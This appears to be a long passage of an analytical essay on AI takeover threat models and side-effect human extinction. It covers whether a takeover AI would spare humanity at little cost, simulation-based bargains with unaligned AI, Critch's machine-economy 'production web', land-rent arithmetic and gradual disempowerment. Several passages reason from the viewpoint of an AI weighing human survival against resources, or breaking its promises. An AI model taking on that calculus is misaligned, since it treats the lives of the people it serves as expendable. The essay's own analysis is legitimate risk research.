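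Cooling a satellite is difficult because, in a vacuum, it can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat radiator at 60 °C sheds about 1.25 kilowatts per square metre if both sides face empty space, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 0.8 square kilometres of radiator. Zhu and Zhu expect orbital clusters to need several square kilometres. They also warn that rockets heat the Earth, so a satellite has to run long enough to make up for its launch.

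Launching equipment into space releases relatively little heat. A rocket the size of SpaceX's Starship burns around 1,000 tonnes of methane, releasing some 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules, to lift about 100 tonnes of cargo. If the cargo draws 50 watts per kilogram, running it in space keeps that much heat off the Earth in about four months.

Companies have started to act on such plans, though mainly to get cheap sunlight and avoid crowded power grids. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission cleared SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites carrying data-centre hardware. Each satellite in the project, called Starmind, would be 70 to 75 metres long (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). The approval is conditional, and the commission has put off deciding on part of the application (EconoTimes, 2026, *FCC Conditionally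 Approves SpaceX Plan*). SpaceX must have its first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and the whole constellation by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*).

Similar projects have multiplied since 2025, according to *US Clears SpaceX to Launch One Million Orbital Data Centre Satellites* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The start-up Starcloud raised $250 million for one in August (Deutscher, 2026, *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*). The rocket company Blue Origin has its own, Project Sunrise. Blue Origin also employs one of the two people who calculated the Kelvin limit, Nachtrieb and Smith, who call collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step". Readers may want to bear this connection in mind, although the physics doesn't depend on it.

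The hardware is at a much earlier stage than the permits. On 1 October, Google launched a test satellite for its Project Suncatcher and plans to experiment with it for a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*, 2026). The satellite is the size of a refrigerator and carries four AI chips. They can run for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat (NPR, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*, 2026).

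Even the full Starmind constellation would move very little power use off the Earth. If each of its million satellites drew 100 kilowatts, together they would use 100 gigawatts, or 0.5 percent of the power people use today. Mines, smelters and rocket factories, which have to grow first, would also have to stay on the ground until machines could build them elsewhere. An indifferent system would move its industry when operating in orbit took fewer resources than operating on land, and this might happen before the heat became deadly or well after.

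Moving industry into orbit would also help only temporarily if growth continued. After energy use reached the level at which its waste heat would warm the Earth by 6 K, another 35 doublings would bring it to the Sun's entire output.

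## Whether sparing humanity would be cheap enough to happen

Premise 5, that the builders neither hold back nor set aside a refuge for people, is the most disputed of the five. An AI that can fill the Earth with industry can probably also build across the solar system and beyond. Keeping people alive would take very little of the resources available to it there and on Earth.

### The cost in time

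To keep people alive, an AI would have to stop expanding on Earth early and do the rest of its building in space, which would take longer. In comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. He estimated that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its total resources. Ryan Greenblatt reached similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He expects that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that AIs would lose "well less than one billionth" of the resources they could eventually reach.

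An AI would lose very little by waiting a month, because its long-run wealth depends on how much of the universe it can reach, and that shrinks slowly as the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay loses three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the total. A month's delay would then lose one part in 60 billion.

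Alien civilisations could increase the loss from a delay by claiming galaxies in the meantime. Matolcsi argues that any expanding ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would already have reached the Earth. On that assumption, he estimates the loss from a year's delay at one part in 100 million at most. The loss from a month's delay would still be below Greenblatt's limit of one billionth, but the loss from a year's delay could be ten times that limit.

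In absolute terms, the same month looks like a large loss, because a quarter of a galaxy is about 25 billion stars, or three for every person alive.

### Cheaper refuges

An AI could also keep people alive without preserving the Earth. Greenblatt thinks keeping the Earth intact would take the most resources, keeping people alive in shelters would take fewer, and keeping them only as uploads (computer emulations of their scanned brains) would take the fewest, perhaps a trillionth of all resources. This table roughly compares the options by the energy they need. It assumes that each person in a shelter needs 10 kilowatts to grow crops under lamps, and that an upload uses as much power as a living brain, about 20 watts.

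| What the AI keeps | Power needed | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth with all its sunlight | 170 million gigawatts | 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| Eight billion people in shelters | 80,000 gigawatts | 2 × 10<sup>−13</sup> |
| Eight billion uploads | 160 gigawatts | 4 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| Ten thousand people in shelters | 0.1 gigawatts | 3 × 10<sup>−19</sup> |

An AI with a tiny concern for people might not preserve the world as it is, because it could keep some people alive with fewer resources. Greenblatt accepts that such an AI might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. If it kept only ten thousand, nearly everyone would die, though humanity would not be extinct. Uploads are harder to classify. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it after thinking it over. People who believe that a copy of a mind is not the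 same person would say that a world containing only uploads had no survivors.

### Seventy-seven dollars

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky answered a simpler version of the argument that sparing humanity would take few resources. This version says that AIs will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. An AI that encloses the Sun but leaves a gap for the Earth's sunlight gives up 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's energy. The same share of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, is $77. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not give up this energy just because the share is small, as Arnault would not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

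Commenters replied that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times that sum, so a prediction that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. He also has a good reason to refuse individual requests, since giving $77 to everyone in the world would cost more than $600 billion. An AI would need to spare only one Earth, and humanity would be asking to keep what it already had. Another commenter doubted that there would be only one request, since every earlier generation of AI might want an Earth too, and added that humans did little to preserve their own evolutionary relatives.

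Yudkowsky meant that Arnault would have to want something to spend even $77 on it, not that he never gives anything away. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", but he couldn't buy everything at that price. His fortune would run out after about two billion random purchases at $77 each, and there are far more than two billion things he could buy.

This is correct, and Christiano and Greenblatt don't deny it. Greenblatt writes that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive, whether their own or supplied by someone else, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. The two sides disagree about how likely an AI is to have such a motive.

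### Concern left over from training

Christiano expects motives to be messy. Humanity, for example, would willingly spend more than a trillionth of its income, or about $100 a year, on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that most people doubt exist. People will have made the AI and dealt with it, so there are many ways it could come to care about them slightly. He knew of no example of an intelligent system that would "robustly not care". One commenter suggested that an AI might learn a general respect for the boundaries of other beings, which would give it a reason not to harm existing humans, though not a reason to create new ones.

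Soares conceded it was moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, and he counted that as killing us.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the companion site to his and Yudkowsky's book, develops the point by arguing that an AI's preferences would affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that eat their hosts alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too. Even if it cared specifically about "free people getting what they want", it could interpret this in many ways. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or give nearly equal weight to all animals and build a paradise for nematode worms.

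These are good reasons to doubt that a slight concern would give people good lives, but weaker reasons to expect extinction. People stuck with the values of the 2020s would still be alive, though a world designed for worms might have no room for people. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* made the related objection that if tiny motives matter, so do tiny motives to do something else with the Earth, such as making it beautiful by a standard that leaves out people. Greenblatt replied that an AI could do most such things and still keep humans alive using few resources.

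Today's language models don't settle whether a future AI would spare humanity, even though many of them seem to care about their users. When a commenter raised this apparent care with Soares in 2023, he replied that being able to predict how a caring person sounds is not much evidence of caring. The commenter pointed out that developers also train these models to favour some kinds of answer, so they do more than predict text. Both points have some merit. A model that reliably behaves kindly has learned something about kindness, but nobody has seen how it would behave if people could no longer correct it.

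### A price or a share

Whether a slight concern for humans saves anyone also depends on the form it takes. A commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. Unless variety matters for its own sake, the shopper spends the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than putting 1 percent of it toward apples.

An AI could care about humanity in the same way. It would wait a month only if humanity's survival were worth more to it than whatever else it could get from 25 billion stars, a quarter of a galaxy. The same reasoning underlies Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem that an agent will strip the resources from a region it cares about if it gains enough elsewhere.

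Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which some agents will give up a small *share* of their resources for something, however much else that share could achieve. He thinks people often behave like this, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter found it absurd to expect this of a superintelligence, arguing that people give up a fixed share because they are bad at grasping large quantities, and that a mind with the same weakness would be worse at many other things.

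But people who refuse to kill for a galaxy may understand its size and still follow a rule against killing, whatever the reward. If training gave an AI such a rule, the number of stars at stake wouldn't affect its choice. An AI that instead weighed its concern for people against the value of the stars would probably choose the stars. There is little evidence about which kind of AI is more likely, because no existing system has faced a choice remotely like this one.

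### Payment from elsewhere

Even an AI that cared nothing for people might keep them alive if aliens paid it to. It might meet aliens as it spread through space, and some of them might value humans, out of kindness or as curiosities. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

This kind of trade favours storing people's minds over leaving people alive. As one of Greenblatt's commenters argued, an AI could sell stored minds to many kinds of buyer, and could rebuild the solar system later if someone wanted it. An AI that left people living on Earth would appeal mostly to buyers who cared about those people's freedom. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that those people considered as bad as death.

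Acausal trade needs no contact between the parties. Each predicts what the other would do and acts accordingly, as if they had made a deal. Christiano also mentions evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that an agent should help others like itself because its own choice is evidence of how they will choose. Soares said that ECL had always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, he calls it a common confusion to think that agents who reason in these ways are "genial and friendly" to one another.

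Matolcsi proposes that humanity, if it succeeds in building a safe superintelligence, later run a great many simulations of societies on the verge of building powerful AI. If an AI takes over a simulated world and permanently commits itself to leaving people unharmed, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it doesn't make that commitment, they stop it, and it can expect at most a server to run on.

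An AI that takes over the real world cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations. If it spares the Earth, it loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. If *p* is the chance that it is in a simulation, sparing the Earth is the better bet when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above one in eleven.

Soares had already raised three doubts about proposals of this sort. First, he thought humanity's success might require extraordinary luck. If it took the equivalent of 75 lucky coin flips, only about one possible world in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> would succeed. Ord's figures imply roughly 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> stars within reach, so even if the survivors gave up everything they had, their offer would amount to about a twenty-fifth of a star. Second, he doubted that the survivors could guess what an AI in another world wanted, because for every AI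 that made paperclips there might be another that made gold obelisks. Third, he expected the survivors to have better uses for their resources.

Matolcsi answers that humanity's chance from its present position is not the relevant one, because any sufficiently similar civilisation could run the simulations, including one whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago. He adds that the simulators could learn what each AI wanted by watching it, and that only some of the survivors would have to contribute resources, which he says he would do himself.

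He also considers the loss from delay, which could be far more than ten planets, and proposes raising the reward to cover it. But he admits that an AI might ignore an argument about simulators it had never seen. The AI would also have to commit before it became clever enough to find out whether its world was real. The arithmetic of the bet is sound, but nobody knows *p*, and the proposal gives people no way to check beforehand that a particular AI would accept it.

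### Trading with people

Perhaps people could secure their survival by working. Under the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
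| Hours to make 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours of work with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia spends 16 hours making 60 buns and 9 hours making 15 hot dogs. Sylvania spends 45 hours making 45 hot dogs. They exchange 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, and each ends up with 30 buns and 30 hot dogs. Yudkowsky's arithmetic is correct, and both countries save time.

But trade saves Freedonia only one hour. If it could save two by seizing Sylvania's land and farming it, Freedonia would gain more from conquest than from trade. Technical progress makes this more likely. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both goods, trade would save it less than four seconds, while it could probably do more with the land than before. The law of comparative advantage assumes that Sylvania keeps its land and that its people stay alive.

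The law also does not guarantee that work pays enough to live on. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920 and about three million by 1960. Horses could still do plenty of work, but once farmers had tractors and trucks, most of that work was worth less than the horses' feed.

A hectare of farmland that could feed 24 people would produce about 360 kilowatts if it were covered with solar panels instead. That is roughly 15 kilowatts per person, enough to run 15 robots that use a kilowatt each. Leaving aside the cost of building the panels and robots, a machine owner who cared only about output would feed a person only if that person did more useful work than 15 robots.

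The economist Henry Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, revised June 2026) gives a much more hopeful analysis. It models a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants something people own, such as zinc for paperclips. If people can punish theft, the superintelligence buys the zinc. If they can't punish theft but can move to a rival superintelligence, it limits what it takes so that they don't leave.

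Even if people have nowhere to go, a patient superintelligence would take only part of what they produce, because ruining them would leave it less to take later. One with no long-term stake in humanity might still pay people in advance, since it cannot steal goods they haven't made yet. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted superintelligence that people can neither punish nor escape.

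All of this depends on people producing something that would take the superintelligence more resources to get without them. A bandit who kills the farmers loses next year's harvest, but an AI with a closed production loop could plant the field itself or put up solar panels, so people could not deter it by threatening to stop work. Thompson's results therefore apply best to the period when machines still need human miners and engineers.

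People might use that period to bargain for protection later. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page on the book's companion site, argues that an AI is unlikely to have a human sense of honour and that nobody can punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. The superintelligence in Thompson's model also keeps a deal only while it has something to gain.

Horses did not die out when their work lost its value. As Soares observed, the ones that remain are there because some people like having them around.

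### When the price is too high

Greenblatt thinks a slight concern for people is more likely than not, though he has become somewhat less optimistic since writing his post. He also describes three conditions under which this concern would not protect people from industrial expansion.

*The AI is impatient.* An AI that values a galaxy equally whenever it gets it would lose one part in 60 billion by waiting a month. An AI that values everything 1 percent less for each year it has to wait would lose about one part in 1,200, which is 50 million times as much, and many human investors are more impatient than that. Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs would have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal from people. This is convincing for an AI that cares mainly about the next few months, but an AI that discounts by 1 percent a year would still find it well worth spending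 several years on a takeover.

Sparing the Earth might add little or no delay. Matolcsi suggests that a sensible AI would think for a long time before launching probes that it might lose control of. If so, it could build its industry somewhere like Mars in the meantime.

*Several AIs are competing and cannot coordinate.* Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AIs as a group gain almost nothing by going a few days faster, but one of them could win a much larger share by doing so. If industry doubles every year, an AI that loses a month ends up about 6 percent behind an otherwise equal rival. If industry doubles every week, the rival ends up about 20 times as large, though at that rate of growth, moving industry off the Earth might take less than a month. Competition between companies could have a similar effect without any takeover.

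Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. A commenter added that several AIs might agree to divide everything among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. But AIs that can make and enforce such an agreement can also share the loss of resources from sparing the Earth, so that none of them falls behind. An AI's slight concern for humanity is least likely to protect people when each AI expects the others to cheat.

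*The AI never gets around to it.* People and organisations are bad at pursuing tiny aims unrelated to their main work, even when those aims take few resources. Someone has to remember the aim, make a plan and see that others follow it. An AI might know that it has a faint wish for people to survive and still never act on it. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely, partly because AIs running a huge industrial expansion might be better than people at handling small tasks. The AI would also have to act during the few years when its industry was growing fastest, because after that there might be nobody left to spare.

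## Extinction through a machine economy, without a takeover

In the version without a takeover, companies automate because their rivals do, and many of the AIs do exactly what their owners ask. The industries that serve people shrink until people can no longer feed themselves. Anyone arguing for this version has to explain why owners would let that happen when their AIs obey them.

### The production web

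Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described this scenario through a story about office software. Several firms sell an AI "management assistant", and managers discover it can do nearly all their work. Companies that use it close deals faster, and the others fall behind. The most automated companies end up trading mostly with each other. Those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Ordinary business decisions have created this closed production loop.

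For a long time people do well out of the web. Goods are cheap, and the workers it replaces retire on generous terms. By the time everyone is sure that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then run down until nobody can live. (Oxygen is a poor candidate, since even burning all the world's fossil fuel would barely reduce it.)

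Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up with the companies, but the ending is the same each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the story, competition to produce keeps the process going, so repairing or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little. He recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as giving each system better goals.

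He also describes a fast version, in which each factory takes six hours to build and produces five more every day. The slow versions are much more plausible, because the fast one implies a doubling time of about nine hours, while Binder estimates about a year for an automated economy.

Critch and Russell (2023) classify large-scale harms from AI in *TASRA* and put the production web among those for which no one in particular is responsible. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People reversed that damage, but they might not be able to reverse damage from the production web, because by then they would need it to live. Even the best ending Critch and Russell describe, an orderly shutdown, brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

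The flash crash shows that automated systems can do great harm without anyone intending it. But it ended before most people had heard of it, whereas the production web would have to keep growing for years in full view.

### Why obedient machines would let their owners die

Some of Critch's readers objected that a company's AI that lets its shareholders starve isn't obedient in any useful sense. They said such an AI is misaligned in the ordinary way, and that the solution is better alignment.

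Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. Suppose a board tells its AI chief executive to check in less often so it can move faster. The AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. The board tells it to go ahead anyway, because rival boards have already done the same. Every board would prefer that they all stopped loosening control, but they never manage to agree to.

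His critics also doubted that competition is strong enough to push people out, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 percent of their output, while one spends a little more on people and reinvests 95 percent. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the generous owner's share of the economy will have shrunk by a little under a third by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. Owners who keep people alive would lose share slowly, unless the others used their lead to attack them.

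In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) instead answered that some owners won't mind. He contrasts the machine economy, which includes mining, construction, manufacturing and freight, with a human economy that serves people and not machines, such as health care, farming, education and entertainment. In what he calls "extinction by industrial dehumanization", the machine economy grows and the human economy shrinks, until pollution, exhausted resources or war kills everyone.

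Obedient AI doesn't prevent this if its owner is content to see humanity replaced. Critch calls that attitude successionism. Critch expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to go along with it, gaining power as they do, until they die too. Some of them care only about their own goals or group, and some never look more than a few years ahead. Others think of AIs as humanity's children, or are in love with one. A few believe that humanity deserves to die, and if they got their way, the extinction would be deliberate rather than a side effect.

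He thinks, based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. These conversations weren't a survey, and someone who says this to a colleague wouldn't necessarily run a steel company on that basis. Successionists would also have to outgrow everyone else, and the reinvestment arithmetic suggests that spending nothing on people gives them only a slight advantage.

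### From business letters to famine

Critch and Tsimerman give the most detailed account of how such a world might run out of food. This table lists the steps in their scenario and the kind of change each step mainly depends on.

| Date in the story | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Language models take over business correspondence | Economic |
| 2027 | Humanoid robots become common as assistants, and professionals need one to keep up | Economic |
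| 2028–29 | People debate whether robots are sentient, and more and more places give them legal rights | Political |
| Around the same time | AI advisers run politicians' policies, and later some AIs hold office themselves | Political |
| 2030 | Robots join the workforce as legal persons and become the main producers and consumers | Economic |
| Later | People become a minority of voters | Political |
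| Later | Solar panels and machine infrastructure become more profitable than crops, and replace them | Economic |
| Later | Food runs short, and in some regions pollution reaches levels toxic to people | Physical |
| Later | Protests fail, and machines kill those who turn to violence | Political |
| Within a few years of the end of farming | Most of the remaining people starve | Physical |

The story's dates are too early. Robots make up about 2 percent of the humanoid figures in its big cities in 2027. In a city of ten million, that would be about 200,000 robots, more than ten times as many humanoids as the world made in 2025. But a delay of ten or twenty years wouldn't weaken the argument.

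The political steps matter more. Robots don't need a vote to run a factory, and if they had none, people would remain the entire electorate. Some countries in the story also ban the ownership of highly intelligent robots, because they regard it as slavery. That takes away the income people might have lived on when their wages disappeared. So the famine depends on two very generous decisions about machines, and voters could refuse both. (The robots also promise to give their earnings to charity, and the story doesn't explain why none of those charities buys food.)

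In the production web, companies become too complicated to audit and too useful to close, even if machines have no rights. This scenario requires fewer conditions to reach the same outcome, but people keep their votes and shares for much longer.

### Bidding for a hectare

The step from crops to panels depends on prices, and one hectare is enough to show how it works.

Farm Policy News' *US Cropland Tops $6,000 per Acre for First Time in 2026* (2026) gives the average rent for American cropland as $160 an acre, or about $395 a hectare. Suppose a hectare yields five tonnes of grain that sell for $200 a tonne, and that seed, fertiliser, machinery and labour cost $600. The farmer can then pay up to $400 in rent. The grain feeds 24 people for a year at about $42 each.

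Suppose a data-centre operator wants the same hectare for solar panels. Panels covering it would deliver about 360 kilowatts on average, or 3.15 million kilowatt-hours a year. If each kilowatt-hour is worth 4 cents to the operator, and the panels and their upkeep cost $120,000 a year, the operator can bid $6,000 a year for the land, already 15 times what the farmer can pay.

Rent is what remains after all other costs, so the operator's top bid rises much faster than output. If better chips double the value of each kilowatt-hour, the top bid goes up 22-fold.

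| Value of a kilowatt-hour | Machine output per hectare | Most the operator can bid | What each of the 24 people must pay for grain to keep the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | $126,000 | $6,000 | $275 |
| 8 cents | $252,000 | $132,000 | about $5,500 |
| 16 cents | $504,000 | $384,000 | about $16,000 |
| 40 cents | $1.26 million | $1.14 million | about $47,500 |

The table includes the last column because the farmer's bid can rise above $400. As fields disappear, grain becomes scarcer and more expensive, and the farmer can bid as much as hungry people are able to pay. In the third row, the figure in that column is more than the average person's share of world output today (about $14,000). These 24 people can starve without anyone deciding that they should, because a landowner only has to accept the better offer.

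The operator would pay this much only if land were so scarce that operators had to bid against each other. So far they have bid high for a few sites. A Kentucky farmer turned down $10 million for 250 acres, or about $99,000 a hectare, according to Farm Policy News' *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids for Land* (2026). In Virginia, Fairfax County's *County Approves Sale of Land on Stonecroft Boulevard* (2026) reports a price of $166.8 million for about 41.7 acres, almost $10 million a hectare. Yet the average price of American cropland rose by only 3.3 percent this year, to about $14,900 a hectare, according to USDA's *Land Values 2026 Summary* (2026). Data centres need sites with good grid connections, which most fields lack. Operators could also fill the deserts with solar panels before using farmland.

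Rents might not rise as the table suggests, either. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy in which automation makes one good very cheap while the supply of land stays fixed. Rents rise only if total spending on the cheap good falls. If its price halves and people buy 50 percent more, their spending on it falls by a quarter, and some of the savings go into bidding for land. If they buy three times as much, their spending rises by half and rents fall. This is a good reason not to assume that automation must make land expensive, but the automated industry in Song's model needs no land, so the model leaves out the operator who wants the hectare for panels.

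### Owners, zoning and taxes

The hectare's owner collects the rent. People who own land, or shares in the machines, can outbid the operator for food as long as they keep what they own. In Song's model, the share of land a group gets to use is a weighted average of its share of purchasing power and its share of land ownership. With equal weights, people with 10 percent of the purchasing power and 60 percent of the land would use 35 percent of the land. If they lost their land, they would use 5 percent. The people in danger are those who have lived on wages and own little, which is most of humanity.

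High prices alone would therefore be much more likely to cause mass death than extinction. Feeding ten thousand people takes about 400 hectares of good farmland. At the rent in the bottom row of the table, that land would cost $456 million a year, which today's richest people could pay for centuries. For everyone to die, the last owners would have to lose their property, or the heat and pollution would have to become so severe that even the rich couldn't buy protection.

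Land also doesn't always go to the highest bidder. *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers* (Ma, 2026) reports that Mervin Raudabaugh, an 86-year-old farmer in Pennsylvania, refused $60,000 an acre. He instead sold the development rights to a farmland trust for just under $2 million, and the land can now be used only for farming. *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that a developer in Prince William County abandoned plans for a data center campus of more than 800 acres after strong public opposition and court rulings that cancelled the zoning approvals.

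These cases show that owners and neighbours can keep land out of the market. But the trust could afford Raudabaugh's farm only because he gave up nearly $14 million, and the Virginia court ruled as it did because of a mistake over newspaper advertising. The land in Fairfax County was public, and the county sold it.

Taxes would be more dependable than farmers' generosity. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses taxing land and energy, because AI needs both and their owners can't easily move them abroad. Its model includes neither, but the effect on the hectare is simple to work out. Crops cover about 11 percent of the world's land. If all land earned the same rent, and governments collected 11 percent of that rent and paid it out to people, people could afford to rent 11 percent of the land, however high rents went. Farmland would probably earn more than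 desert, so the tax would have to be higher than 11 percent, but not enormous. Such a tax would stop the bidding from starving anyone as long as governments kept collecting it and paying it out.

### How those protections might weaken

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give reasons to doubt that governments would. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well today largely because they need people to function. About 60 percent of American output pays for labour, and governments depend on people for taxes, administration and military service. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens educated, content or represented. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that are funded by oil revenue and are less accountable to their citizens.

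The argument also involves force. Even a dictator has to fear an uprising and needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Automated police wouldn't refuse, and could spot a revolt before it started.

Kulveit and colleagues do not think redistribution solves the problem either. It replaces lost income, but it makes people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. AI companies can also use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. People might even get richer for years while their share of the economy shrank, so they would have little reason to object. Later, they would struggle to afford land, energy and food, or find that the supply chains for human goods had shut down because too few buyers were left.

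The comparison with oil states only partly supports this argument. Oil money can weaken people's control over their rulers, but it has seldom led those rulers to let them starve. Several oil states are undemocratic, but they also give their citizens cheap fuel, housing and public jobs. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. However, even the richest oil state still needs some of its people as soldiers and officials, so there is no precedent for a government that needs nobody.

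In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises these gradual scenarios for depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Every feedback in them makes things worse, whereas in history people notice what a technology is doing to them, argue about it and organise. The angry meetings over data centres in Virginia and Pennsylvania are a small example. But Jedlička expects the fear of advanced AI to cause upheaval of its own, perhaps before the technology arrives.

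He is probably right that people would resist, but the outcome would depend on when they did. People can strike while companies need workers, and vote out a government while votes still decide who governs. A famine would give them a far stronger motive than a noisy data centre, but it might come after they had lost both powers. Critics of Critch's 2021 essay added that a few governments control most of the world's AI industry and could force it to slow down. Honest AI advisers would tell the leaders of those governments that they were going to die along with everybody else. This is a strong objection to any scenario in which the AIs are obedient and the danger is easy to foresee.

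### Selection without a plan

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that even well-designed machines with sensible owners would eventually ruin the Earth. Their theory, substrate-needs convergence, is about AGI that has become a self-sufficient population of machines. According to *The convergent dynamic we missed*, the parts of such a population keep changing as factories make new hardware and software learns. Parts whose effects on their surroundings happen to help them last or multiply become more common, whether or not any machine has that goal.

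Machines and people need different surroundings. Damp air and oxygen, for example, corrode metal, so a part that happened to make the air around it drier might last longer than its neighbours. According to the theory, small effects like this would add up over many generations of hardware to a planet that suits machines and kills people. *The convergent dynamic we missed* adds that no control system could catch all these effects, because machines affect their surroundings in far more ways than any built-in check can detect and correct. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts on the theory, concludes that nobody can build AGI that is compatible with biological life, even in principle, so the only safe choice is not to build AGI at all.

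In an exchange under *The Control Problem*, a critic asked why this outcome was logically necessary, since machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that the critic was thinking of robots that decide to cover the Earth, while the theory is about changes that nobody decides on. This answers the point about planning but not the one about space, because machines that do well there would be under no pressure to change the Earth's air.

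Another objection is that selection needs variation, and error-correcting codes can make copying mistakes as rare as an engineer likes. Exact copying would prevent evolution if everyone agreed to freeze a design, but companies change their designs on purpose, and the changes that sell best spread.

The modest form of the theory, that machine systems which expand will become more common among many competing ones, is plausible. Critch says something similar about companies. The strong form, that no one could ever keep such a population in check, needs a proof, and the limits its supporters describe are far from proving it. People choose which crops and farm animals breed, and so keep them very different from what natural selection would produce. The theory also gives no timescale, so the process might take centuries. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, an outsider's summary, takes no side,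 though its writer became less sceptical while working on it.

### Faster routes, and Critch's remedy

A reader of Critch's 2024 essay raised a problem for all the slow scenarios. The reader argued that technology advanced enough to replace every industry would also make it easy to kill everyone, and that defence would be much harder than attack. Somebody would probably use the technology as a weapon, deliberately or by accident, long before the last farm closed. Critch agreed for extinctions that finish within about ten years, but his own scenario runs until as late as 2050. He also classifies a case as loss of control if people lose control of an AI and its industry then kills them.

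That answer allows enough time for the slow process, but the faster danger remains. Industry would be the final cause of extinction only if the world went decades without using cheap and terrible weapons, yet still failed to protect its farmland. A world that could control such weapons might well be able to pass a land tax, although the incentives differ. Governments have strong reasons to keep weapons away from their enemies, while each additional solar farm earns its host country money.

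Critch proposes strengthening the industries that serve people rather than machines. Health care, farming, education, entertainment and environmental restoration all have a commercial interest in keeping humans alive and well. If they grow rich enough from AI, they can lobby for humanity as other industries lobby for themselves. He chose health care and co-founded a company in it, so he has a stake in the idea.

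The reader who expected faster routes to extinction also asked how people could keep up this lobbying without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, so they have to keep some power over the economy. He sees these industries as a way to do that while they still have it. Another reader thought political support was the smaller problem, since most powerful people would strongly oppose human extinction. This reader's concern was that people might not agree that extinction was coming or on what to do about it, though AI could help them agree.

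Small industries can have enough political influence to protect themselves. American farms produce only about 1 percent of the country's output, yet in some years they receive tens of billions of dollars in government support. Farming is also the industry on Critch's list that would compete with solar panels for land. But farm lobbies have this influence in countries where farmers vote and everybody else can pay for food. If their customers lost their incomes, hospitals and farms would soon have little money for lobbying.

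## What construction has done so far to species, communities and local climates

Nobody has seen an industry that runs without people, but people have built over other species' habitats, and over each other's homes, for centuries. In most of these cases, a stronger party wanted the land or the river and had nothing against whoever lived there. The argument for side-effect extinction assumes the same about machines.

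### Species

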